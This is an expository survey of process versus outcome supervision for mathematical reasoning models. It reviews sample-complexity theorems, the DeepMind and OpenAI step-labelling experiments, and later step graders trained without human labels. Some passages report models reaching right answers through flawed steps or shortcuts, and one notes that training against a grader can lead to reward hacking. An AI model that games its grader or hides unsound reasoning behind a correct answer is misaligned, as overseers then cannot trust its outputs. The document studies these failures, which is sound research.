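When rewards are summed, a learner loses little efficiency by seeing only the totals. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) allow each step a reward of up to 1 and ask how many attempts a learner needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. With good coverage, a learner that sees only totals needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, ignoring logarithms. Learners that see every reward need at least on the order of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The hardest case for totals has one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions, so the extra factor of $H$ comes from the missing labels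 alone. Learning from comparisons between pairs of whole attempts gives the same dependence on $H$.

If the outcome is instead the product of the step rewards, one failed step makes it zero. Ren and Xie prove that a learner may then need a number of attempts that grows like $2^H$, even with $C_{\text{sa}} \le 2$. The hard case resembles a combination lock with $H$ two-way switches. Someone with a log of random settings that shows only whether each one opened the lock learns almost nothing until a setting succeeds. By their bound, getting within 1/8 of the best success rate takes at least 256 attempts for 10 switches and about 268 million for 30. If the log showed whether each switch was right, a single attempt would reveal the combination.

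Proofs resemble the lock more than the shopping receipts, because one false step can invalidate the whole proof. But the bound describes the worst case, and a trained model does not choose its steps at random. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 35% of ten-step solutions correctly, so the labels on its answers are informative. The bound matters most for problems that the model almost never solves.

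Ren and Xie's result is consistent with the theorem about totals, even though coverage is good in both, because the two describe the state differently. If the state contains every switch set so far, as a language model's text would, the lock's outcome is an ordinary reward on the last step, and the theorem applies. Coverage is then $2^H$, so the theorem's guarantee is exponential too.

For a learner that collects its own attempts, outcomes are likewise enough in some problems but not in others. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that learns from outcomes using a number of attempts that grows only polynomially with the number of steps, if some single distribution of data would cover every policy reasonably well. They also show that outcomes may not be enough even when solutions are short, using a two-step problem whose reward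 depends on $d$ features. Known algorithms need on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts if they receive step rewards, but any algorithm that receives only outcomes needs a number exponential in $d$.

### Long chains and labels every few steps

On a long chain, later steps can blur the traces of an early mistake. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, analyses this for factory lines as well as for reasoning. The state of a partial solution is its meaning, not its wording. Let $\Delta^2$ measure how different the states just after step $t$ are when that step is good and when it is bad. Each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of this difference. For example, if every step has a 5% chance of turning a good state bad or a bad one good, $\eta = (1 - 0.1)^2 = 0.81$. If $\eta$ is below 1, telling a good step $t$ from a bad one by final outcomes takes at least

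$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

outcomes once the remaining signal is weak, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error of the test. Solving for the distance gives what Emadi calls the critical horizon, roughly

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

With a million outcomes and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, it is about 109 steps when $\eta = 0.9$ and about 32 when $\eta = 0.7$. Doubling the number of outcomes when $\eta = 0.9$ adds fewer than seven steps.

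Emadi defines $k$-step supervision, which labels steps $k$, $2k$, $3k$ and so on, plus the final outcome. It is nearly full process supervision when $k = 1$ and outcome supervision when $k \ge H$. Intermediate checks shorten the distance the signal has to travel. If every step preserves the same fraction of the signal, even spacing best protects the worst-placed step. A 300-step chain would need two intermediate checks with a horizon of 109 steps, and nine with a horizon of 32. The number of checks has to grow at least in proportion to $H/\log H$ to stop the number of attempts from growing exponentially with $H$, so the gaps between checks can lengthen only very slowly.

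These calculations assume that a check assesses the solution so far, but each label in the definition of $k$-step supervision concerns only one step. A grader who confirms only that step 20 follows from step 19 may have no evidence about an error at step 12.

The same inequalities imply that at a distance of 109 steps, in the example with $\eta = 0.9$, whether a step is good or bad changes the chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points. The effect can be this small because later work repairs or bypasses the error, in which case the developer loses few correct answers by missing it but still has an unsound step. It can also be this small because the model nearly always fails whatever it does at step $t$, as with the lock. In that case the horizon can lengthen as the model improves. Emadi leaves estimating $\eta$ and $\Delta^2$ from data to future work, so the formula cannot yet be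 used to decide how often to check a particular reasoning model.

Emadi also points out that a developer with step labels still has to decide how to combine them. A 100-step solution with 99% accuracy per step has 99 correct steps on average, but only a 37% chance of being entirely correct. Adding up step grades therefore rewards solutions that are mostly right. Rewarding only flawless solutions sets the right goal but gives a weak training signal early on. At 95% accuracy per step, its gradient is about 0.6% as large as the sum's. Emadi suggests starting with the sum and shifting towards the stricter goal as the model improves. In a small test on 50 model-written solutions to grade-school problems, 16% earned at least four-fifths of the available step credit but had a wrong answer.

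### Learning from worked examples

A model can also learn from examples of steps, without anyone grading its own attempts. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this. An unknown rule maps the text so far to the next token. Applying it $T$ times produces a chain, whose last token is the answer. The paper studies how many examples a learner needs when it sees prompts with only answers, and when it sees prompts with whole chains.

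The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the class of possible rules is. For rules that output 0 or 1, the standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension $d$, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Learning to predict one token with error at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, takes on the order of $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples. Joshi and colleagues proved that the number grows at most in proportion to the chain length $T$ when the learner sees only answers, and at most in proportion to $\log T$ when it sees chains.

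Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, showed that with chains the number of training examples needed does not have to grow with $T$ if $d$ is finite. With answers alone, almost any growth rate is possible, from no growth to growth proportional to $T$, depending on the class of rules. Seeing the chain may therefore reduce the number of examples by a factor of $T$ or hardly at all.

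One of their constructions shows where the saving comes from. The rule contains a secret string of 0s and 1s. If the text so far matches the start of the string, the rule outputs the next bit, and otherwise it outputs 0. Suppose the string starts with ten zeros, the chain has ten tokens, and the prompts consist of one to ten zeros. The answer to a prompt of $k$ zeros is bit $k + 10$, so a learner that sees only answers needs all ten prompts to find bits 11 to 20. The chain for the longest prompt contains all ten bits, and therefore the answer to every prompt. A chain that only repeated its answer would save nothing. The 2025 paper measures how much a chain helps on a given task with a quantity called *CoT Information*, which replaces $\varepsilon$ in the bound on the number of examples.

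Later work showed that even copying the whole chain exactly is no harder than this. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, found that getting every token right need not take more examples than the usual rate for predicting a single token. Li's method is computationally intractable. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, replaced it with a simple majority vote on each token among predictors trained on random resamples of the examples. Each predictor may go wrong somewhere in a long chain, but most of them are right at each step. For chains of 1,000 tokens and a 5% risk of failure, 16 predictors are enough, and the number of examples is optimal for two-token vocabularies.

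These theorems assume that the learner imitates correct chains and that the rule that produced them belongs to the class of rules the learner considers. The basic framework also assumes that each prompt has only one right answer. Hanneke and colleagues note that theorem proving does not fit this assumption, since a statement can have many valid proofs.

### What the assumptions leave out

The results disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they assume different things about the outcome and the data.

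| Work | Main assumptions | Price of seeing only outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Fixed log with good coverage; outcome is a sum | At most polynomial in the number of steps |
| Ren and Xie | Fixed log with good coverage; outcome is a sum or a product | One factor of $H$ for sums; up to exponential for products |
| Chen and colleagues | Learner gathers its own data; outcome is a sum | Polynomial with good coverage; exponential in some other problems |
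| Emadi | Every later step blurs the signal | Exponential in the distance to the next check |
| Hanneke and colleagues | Correct examples from one fixed rule | Between nothing and a factor of $T$ |

Most of the theorems concern the number of examples a learner needs, not the amount of computation. The algorithms of Jia, Ren, Chen and their colleagues search for the best-fitting functions in a large class, which may be infeasible for a neural network. Altabaa and colleagues need only a few predictors, but they assume a procedure that finds a rule reproducing every training chain. Joshi and colleagues do address computation, and describe a class of rules that can express any computation and can feasibly be learned from chains. None of these results establishes how much computation a developer would save by labelling steps for a large language model.

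The theorems also assume that labels are not systematically wrong. Ren and Xie allow random noise in the outcome, and Emadi allows checks that sometimes miss errors or raise false alarms. More data can average out these mistakes, but it cannot correct for a grader who consistently accepts a persuasive false step.

The results also don't make an answer key a test of whether the steps are sound. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, as does dividing the top and bottom by 16. Outcome labels can distinguish the two methods only on fractions where cancelling gives a wrong answer, however many attempts a learner sees.

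## Experiments with steps graded by people

The early evidence on whether step labels from people are worth their cost comes from two experiments on mathematics problems, one at DeepMind in 2022 and one at OpenAI in 2023. Their results seem to disagree. DeepMind's models got about as many answers right whether they were supervised on every step or only on final answers, while OpenAI's grader picked out right answers more often when it had learned from step labels.

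### How DeepMind trained its models

Uesato and colleagues used a language model with 70 billion parameters and grade-school math word problems from the GSM8K dataset. They used 7,118 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. Some of their models started "few-shot", with five worked examples in the prompt and no other human-written solutions. Others first learned to imitate solutions that people had written for the training problems. The researchers count this imitation as process supervision because people supplied every step, although nobody graded the model's own steps.

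Most of the models then went through expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at each training problem, a filter selects some for the model to imitate, and the cycle repeats. The filter determines the kind of supervision. In final-answer training, the filter keeps attempts whose answer matches the key. In ORM training, an outcome reward model scores 96 attempts and the filter keeps the best. In PRM training, the model proposes 96 versions of its next step, a process reward model picks one, and the model continues until it reaches an answer or has written 15 steps.

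At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to every problem, and the researchers chose one either by majority voting or with a reward model. Majority voting finds the most common answer and picks a random solution that reaches it. The other method weights each solution's vote by its reward model score, then picks the highest-scoring solution that has the winning answer.

To create training labels for the PRM, annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. All steps before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. To make the most of a small budget, the researchers collected labels only on problems where the majority vote of the imitation model was wrong. This gave them 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems.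 Because this was so little data, they adjusted the finished ORM with the new labels instead of training the PRM from scratch. The two graders therefore had much in common from the start.

### Similar answers, different steps

Without a reward model, the few-shot model trained on final answers got 23.5% of the test problems wrong, and the model trained to imitate human solutions got 22.3% wrong. When an outcome reward model (ORM) chose the solutions, the error rates fell to 16.6% and 14.8%. If only the answers matter, outcome supervision was nearly as good and needed far less labeling, since a final answer is one to four tokens long and a written solution takes hundreds.

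The models differed more in trace error, the share of correct-answer solutions with at least one wrong step. For each model, two raters checked solutions to 200 problems that the model had answered correctly. In the table, the low end of each range counts only solutions in which both raters found an error, and the high end counts those in which either did.

| Starting point | Further training | Chosen by | Wrong answers | Trace error (range) |
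|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Human solutions | None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Few-shot | Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
| Few-shot | ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) |
| Human solutions | None | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |
| Human solutions | None | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5%) |
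| Human solutions | Final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9%) |
| Human solutions | ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8%) |
| Human solutions | PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) |

One trace error came from a problem about a leaking boat that takes on two litres of water for every ten feet a woman rows. She has 80 feet to go, so the answer is 16 litres. The few-shot model trained on final answers wrote that the boat took on 0.2 litres for every ten feet, calculated a total of 1.6 litres, and then gave 16 as its final answer.

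Uesato and colleagues report that reinforcement learning directly on final answers gave a few-shot model a trace error of 12.4% at best, compared with 3.8% for their process-based method. But a model that imitated human solutions before the same kind of final-answer training had a trace error of 3.7%. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from starting with human-written solutions, and little from grading steps during reinforcement learning.

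The raters' disagreement also makes the size of the difference uncertain. They agreed on 87% of the solutions, but most solutions were sound, so two raters who approved nearly everything would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and it was only 0.34. On the training data, where raters had to find the first mistake, it was 0.915. The researchers suggest that solutions with a wrong answer usually contain one clear mistake, while an error that leaves the answer correct is harder to judge. They published five trace errors picked at random, and thought one was a correct solution whose rater had objected to a blank line. If we count only errors that both raters marked, 12.4% falls to 2.1% and 3.8% falls to 0.5%, or about four solutions in 200 compared with one.

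### An outcome grader that tracked the steps

The ORM's training labels recorded only whether the final answer was right. Yet across all the steps in a validation set, its predictions matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the outcome labels (77%), which surprised the researchers.

Part of this follows from how the labels work. If a solution goes wrong at its fifth step and ends in a wrong answer, its outcome label is "incorrect" at every step, including the four sound ones. A grader that cannot foresee the mistake will approve those four, as the human labels do. But Uesato and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked only at the last step, where the two kinds of label differ only if a solution reaches the right answer despite a flawed step. So the ORM seems to have learned to detect bad steps. The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the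 network than working out the answer, but they warn that this may be particular to mathematics. The validation set also had only 162 solutions.

Training a model with an outcome grader that detects bad steps can make the model produce fewer of them. When the few-shot model was trained on ORM scores instead of answer checks, its trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% and its wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 13.8%, even though no person had graded steps for the training. However, the fall in trace error came entirely from solutions on which the two raters disagreed. The rate of errors that both raters found rose from 2.1% to 2.6%.

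For models that began with human solutions, training on PRM scores was no better than training on ORM scores. This was a weak test of step grading because the PRM started out as the ORM and learned from fewer than 10,000 labels.

Reward models were also useful for deciding when not to answer. When the imitation model with a PRM declined the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, its error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. This was about a fivefold reduction, compared with threefold for the few-shot model trained on final answers. Uesato and colleagues think sounder steps may make a grader's confidence more trustworthy, but did not test this.

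However they were supervised, all of these models got 60–70% of the answers wrong on a harder set of problems, the introductory algebra questions in a collection of competition problems called MATH.

### Labelling up to the first error

Lightman and colleagues tested mainly on MATH and built their large models from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback. One model, the generator, wrote all the solutions. They fine-tuned it briefly to put each step on its own line and did not train it with reinforcement learning. They were studying the graders that chose among the generator's solutions.

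Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label was for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. DeepMind had roughly one-eightieth as many labels. The training problems included 4,500 from the original MATH test set, so the researchers tested their graders on the other 500.

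One problem in the dataset is to find the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The first two steps of one solution only state a plan, and the labeller marked them neutral. The third step factorises 200,000 as $2^9 \cdot 5^4$ instead of $2^6 \cdot 5^5$. The labeller marked that step negative and left the later ones ungraded. The solution's final answer is 320,000, but the correct answer is 40,000.

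Those later steps show why graders usually stop at the first error. Several of them factorise 20! correctly. The last one combines the two factorisations properly but starts from a false premise, so a grader could reasonably mark it correct or incorrect. For the same reason, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked annotators only for the earliest error in *ProcessBench*, a test of how well models find mistakes.

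Lightman and colleagues had steps labeled only up to the first error, partly to make the comparison between the two kinds of supervision fair. Under this rule, step labels add only the location of the first error, if there is one, to a label on the whole solution. Stopping there also keeps the labeling effort comparable on problems without an answer key, since a person who judges such a solution wrong has to find a mistake in it anyway.

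### Choosing which solutions to label

Labelling obvious mistakes teaches a PRM little, so Lightman and colleagues tried to show their labellers convincing wrong-answer solutions, meaning ones that the current PRM scored highly. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. As labels came in, the researchers retrained the PRM several times and used the new version to select the next solutions.

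Repeating the whole collection with different selection rules would have been too expensive, so the researchers estimated the benefit with smaller models, using their large PRM in place of human labellers. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions they then selected, four-fifths were the wrong-answer solutions it rated most convincing, and the rest were the most convincing of those that remained. They estimated that this made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random. Retraining the small PRM between rounds, as they had done with the human labellers, was unstable and brought no improvement, and they could not find out why.

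Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) later tested a different rule in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*. They gave one network several scoring heads and requested labels only where the heads disagreed or their average score showed low confidence. Their PRM matched one trained on all 100,000 labelled solutions while using half the labelling budget. In both studies a model supplied the labels, so neither measured how much labelling selection saves when tired or inconsistent people do the grading.

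### Picking one solution out of 1,860

The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems. The PRM's top-ranked solution had the right answer on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM's and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead widened as the number of solutions per problem grew. With more solutions, at least one is more likely to be right, but a grader also has more chances to rank a convincing wrong one highest.

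The ranking held overall on recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with 100 candidates for each of 234 questions. The PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. In calculus, however, the ORM scored 68.9%, well below majority voting at 80.0%, and the PRM scored 86.7%. On the competition questions, both graders scored far above majority voting, and the PRM's lead over the ORM amounted to three or four questions out of 84.

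These results do not isolate the effect of the labels, because the two graders were trained on different solutions. The PRM was trained on the selected solutions, and the ORM on 100 random solutions per problem, a set more than ten times as large that included none of the PRM's solutions. Training the ORM only on the PRM's solutions would have been unfair too, because most of them had wrong answers. The ORM's labels also came from an answer check, which accepts solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

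To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues trained three series of small graders on identical sets of solutions, changing only the labels. The graders started from models with about 1/200 of the large models' pretraining compute. One series learned from the large PRM's labels for each step up to the first error, another from its label for the whole solution, and the third from a check of the final answer.

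Step labels gave the best grader at every amount of data, from one solution per problem to 200. Training on the PRM's whole-solution verdicts gave better graders than training on answer checks. The experiment thus found separate benefits from rejecting solutions that reach the answer by luck and from knowing where a wrong solution first fails. Lightman and colleagues regard the whole-solution verdict as the more relevant baseline, because they think MATH makes lucky answers unusually common. A developer with only an answer key would still be limited to answer checks.

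This comparison was cleaner, but a model did the labelling. The large PRM had learned from human labels, but it applies whatever standard it learned more uniformly than a group of labellers would, so the size of the advantage might be different with human labels throughout.

### Why the two studies differ

The choice of problems probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Zheng and colleagues had experts check correct-answer solutions from twelve openly available models. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions for GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and in 18.8% of those for MATH. These models were newer than DeepMind's, so DeepMind's rates may have differed, but the results suggest that outcome labels on GSM8K are nearly equivalent to labels for sound reasoning, which left less for step labels to correct.

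OpenAI's setup was also more favorable to step labels than DeepMind's, with a stronger base model, 80 times as many labels and a PRM that did not start as an ORM. Its reward models chose from up to 1,860 candidate solutions, compared with 96 in DeepMind's study. The PRM's lead grew with the number of candidates, so a study with fewer would tend to find a smaller gap.

The two experiments also measured different things. Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions by their final answers, so some of the solutions counted as correct in their 78.2% may contain wrong steps. Only DeepMind's study has direct evidence on whether the reasoning was sound, and its ratings were noisy.

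Lightman and colleagues also tested their graders only on selecting from finished solutions. A grader that does this well may do worse as a source of reward, because training against it can lead to reward hacking. OpenAI went beyond the experiment in its announcement, describing the work as training a model by rewarding each correct step and claiming a "negative alignment tax" in mathematics. An alignment tax is the performance that a developer gives up by using a safer method, so a negative one would mean that the safer method also performs better. The researchers found that step labels make a grader better at selecting solutions, but they didn't test whether a model rewarded for its steps reasons more soundly or is easier to oversee, because they never trained one. OpenAI did caution that nobody knew how far the results would apply beyond mathematics.

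### Harder problems and costlier labels

Neither benchmark is difficult for later models. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classes problem sets drawn from GSM8K and MATH as easy, and reports that GPT-5 Pro scored over 96.5% on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong high-school students. A difference of a few points on MATH is no longer much help in deciding how to train a current model.

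PRM800K stayed useful longer than the scores reported with it. In late 2024, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the dataset, and it found the first error in a solution more reliably than the other open process reward models (PRMs) they tested.

Trace error persists because the problems got harder as the models improved. The same expert checks that found wrong steps in 3.5% of correct-answer solutions on GSM8K found them in 32.2% on one set of olympiad problems and 51.8% on another. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that people found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of 117 correct answers to competition problems. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), experts with doctorates judged 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hard mathematics and science questions, without knowing which model wrote each one. They classed 35.2% of all the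 solutions, and 45.9% of those in mathematics, as shortcuts that evaded the intended reasoning. A shortcut need not contain a false step, so this measure is related to trace error but not the same.

People have found these harder solutions difficult to grade. Even for grade-school problems, DeepMind accepted only 21 of 91 candidate annotators, after a test in which they had to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions. It later discarded the work of four of the 21, about a fifth of the training labels. It also stopped asking annotators to rewrite faulty steps, because some stuck too closely to the reference solution even when the model had taken a different, valid approach.

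Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise to grade solutions to olympiad problems, but even they hesitated until they had a reference solution. Three people graded each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly for lack of agreement. *LSR-Ben* (2026), which covers science and logic puzzles, also used three annotators per solution to find the first error, and discarded about 15%.

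The work of labelling steps also grows faster than the work of labelling answers. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) puts the number of step judgements on the order of $Nnm$ for $N$ questions, $n$ attempts at each and $m$ steps per attempt. If every question has a single known answer, outcome labels require only those $N$ answers, because a program can check every attempt against the known answer. For 1,000 questions with 100 attempts of ten steps each, people would have to judge a million steps but supply only 1,000 answers. Stopping at the first error reduces the number of steps to judge, but entirely correct solutions still need every step judged.

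Grading steps by hand is slow when the problems are hard. In a recent study, Pandit and colleagues had annotators grade every step of 200 solutions, a mix of proofs and answers, that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. The annotators counted any step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong. Grading the 1,860 steps took over 500 hours, including three rounds of review, or about 16 minutes a step. At that rate, grading a dataset the size of PRM800K would take about 215,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work for one person.

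## Step graders trained without human labels

When each step takes 16 minutes to label, people cannot label enough hard solutions to train a grader. Since 2023, researchers have therefore tried to get labels from models. Early methods replaced the human grader with an answer key and many rollouts. Some methods from 2025 and 2026 need no answer key.

### Labels from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure it, they cut a solution off after step $i$ and had a language model, the completer, finish it $N$ times. If the completions end in the answers $a_1, \ldots, a_N$ and the correct answer is $a^*$, the hard and soft estimates of the step's quality are

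$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \max_j \mathbf{1}\{a_j = a^*\}, \qquad y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_j = a^*\}.$$

A step's hard estimate is 1 if any completion from that step reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Its soft estimate is the share of completions that do. Sampling eight completions per step produced step labels for about 440,000 solutions without human grading.

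If a solution simplifies 16/64 by canceling the sixes, nearly all rollouts from that step end in the correct answer, 1/4, so both estimates rate the invalid step as good. Checking final answers against the answer key cannot reveal the error, whether the grade is for the step or the whole solution.

A valid step that is hard to continue from gets a low score. Suppose another solution rewrites 16/64 as $2^4/2^6$, and the completer handles exponents so poorly that it reaches 1/4 only one time in ten. The soft estimate will be about 0.1, and the hard estimate will be 0 whenever all eight completions fail, which happens 43% of the time. Now suppose a third solution contains a false step, which the completer corrects one time in ten. The labels for this step follow the same distribution, so no number of rollouts can distinguish the valid step from the false one.

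Extra rollouts also make the hard estimate more likely to mark a false step as correct. If each completion has a one-in-ten chance of recovering from a false step, at least one of four recovers 34% of the time, and at least one of 64 almost always does. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. Hard estimates from a 70-billion-parameter completer agreed with the hand labels on 86% of the steps when $N$ was 4, and less often when $N$ was larger. The soft estimates kept improving as $N$ grew, but graders trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

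One of these graders, used to choose among 256 solutions by a Llama 2 model, picked a correct one for 44.5% of the MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for majority voting. In another comparison on MATH, training on rollout labels produced a better grader than training on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the rollout-labeled dataset being four times as large, and partly to a mismatch between PRM800K's solutions, which came from GPT-4, and those of the weaker models being graded.

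### Searching for the first error

Running $k$ rollouts from each of $M$ steps takes $kM$ rollouts per solution. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced this number with OmegaPRM, which looks only for the first error. It splits a solution with a wrong answer in half and runs rollouts from the midpoint. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, it treats the first half as sound and searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half. A 16-step solution then takes four splits, or 32 rollouts instead of 128 when $k = 8$. However, one misleading set of rollouts sends the search into the wrong half.

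OmegaPRM also stores all its rollouts in a tree and searches the most instructive ones next. Part of the rule for choosing among them is the score

$$Q = \alpha^{1-c}\,\beta^{\ell/L},$$

where $c$ is the share of rollouts from the same starting point that succeeded, $\ell$ is the length of this rollout in tokens, and $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $L = 500$. A 500-token failure scores 0.84 if 90% of its siblings succeeded and 0.48 if only 10% did. The search thus favours mistakes that the model should have avoided. On the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, while labelling every step in turn produced 200,000.

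Luo and colleagues report that their grader raised a Gemini Pro model's accuracy on MATH from 51% on single attempts to 69.4%. An ordinary majority vote over 64 attempts already reached 67.2%, so the grader added 2.2 points, or 11 problems out of 500. A grader trained on PRM800K added 0.4 points. Luo and colleagues' method still needs questions with known answers.

### Testing whether graders find errors

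A grader can be good at picking right answers without recognising bad steps. ProcessBench, the source of the expert-checked error rates above, tests whether graders can identify the first wrong step in a solution, or report that there is none, across 3,400 solutions. In one example, the task is to find a whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 with $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then uses $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$, which is missing a minus sign. A grader gets credit for this example only if it identifies that step as the first error.

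Let $a$ be the share of flawed solutions in which the grader names the right step, and $b$ the share of sound solutions that it passes. Zheng and colleagues score graders by the harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

usually written as a percentage. A grader that passes everything scores 0. One that passes 97% of sound solutions but finds only 25% of the errors scores about 40.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, used this test in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They had built a grader from rollouts on about 500,000 problems, but it chose answers no better than majority voting. They then compared graders trained on step labels from different sources. The table gives each grader's accuracy in choosing among eight solutions, averaged over seven sets of problems, and its average score on ProcessBench.

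| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | Right answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A 72-billion-parameter model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Majority voting got 66.2%, more than any of the graders. In the last three rows, the graders that were better at finding errors were slightly worse at choosing answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that choosing among eight solutions is scored only on the final answer, so a grader loses points when it rejects a solution that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. The hardest part of ProcessBench has 259 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. The grader trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 1.2% of them (about three),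 and the one trained on human labels found it in 28.2%.

The grader trained on Qwen's rollouts also rejected many sound solutions. On one set of olympiad problems, it passed only 41% of them, while the grader trained on a model's judgements passed 97%. Completions of hard problems often fail even from a valid step, so the first grader may have learned to reject valid steps.

Developers can also unintentionally return to outcome supervision by tuning process reward models on how well they select answers. Four of the openly available graders that Zhang and colleagues examined gave the last step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, and the lowest score largely determines a solution's ranking, so these graders worked much like outcome reward models.

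Multiplying the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, doesn't suit a grader trained on rollouts. If the chance of reaching the right answer is 60% after each of three steps, the solution has a 60% chance of being right, but the product of the scores is 22%. The last score already covers the whole solution, and Zhang and colleagues found that using it alone worked better for these graders.

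To fix this, they kept a solution for training only if the rollouts and a judging model agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the solutions passed this filter, and a grader trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. A larger run of the same procedure produced a 7-billion-parameter grader that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. On the filtered data, hard labels worked much better than soft ones, and the best rule marked a step as wrong only if all eight completions failed. Luo and colleagues had found soft labels better in a small test, but they had not used a judge to filter their labels.

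### Correctness or progress

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of rollout labels to the fact that they estimate how likely the model is to succeed after a step, whereas the step's correctness doesn't depend on what the model writes next. A grader trained on these labels is a value model, which predicts success from a given point.

Other researchers want a step's reward to depend on what happens afterwards. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues argue in *Rewarding Progress* (2024) that it should measure progress, meaning the change that the step makes to the chance of a right answer. This is the advantage $A^\mu$ from the theory of learning from totals. Suppose a completer that is poor with exponents reduces 16/64 correctly 80% of the time when it starts from the bare question:

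| Next step | Valid | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The fraction is 16/64" | Yes | 0.8 | 0 |
| "Cancel the sixes" | No | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| "Divide both by 16" | Yes | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| "Write it as $2^4/2^6$" | Yes | 0.1 | −0.7 |

A reward for progress treats cancelling and dividing alike and penalises a valid rewriting. A reward for correctness gives full marks to a model that restates the question ten times, and it cannot show which of two valid routes the model can finish. Progress is the better target for a developer who wants only right answers, but the wrong one when a reader will rely on the steps. The proof by Jia and colleagues that maximising the sum of advantages also maximises the true reward supports using progress in the first case. Progress also depends on which completer continues the solution. One that could handle exponents would give the last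 step in the table +0.2, although the step would be no more valid.

Human labels do not measure pure correctness either, since DeepMind's annotators also marked steps that the model would have to undo.

### Graders that reason before judging

The first results on ProcessBench, from late 2024, suggested another way to build a grader. Zheng and colleagues prompted general language models to criticise each solution paragraph by paragraph. GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, a reasoning model, scored 87.9, while the best openly available process reward model scored 42.1. The prompted models could work through a step in writing before judging it, while the reward models had to score it without writing anything first. Developers train generative process reward models to work through each step in the same way.

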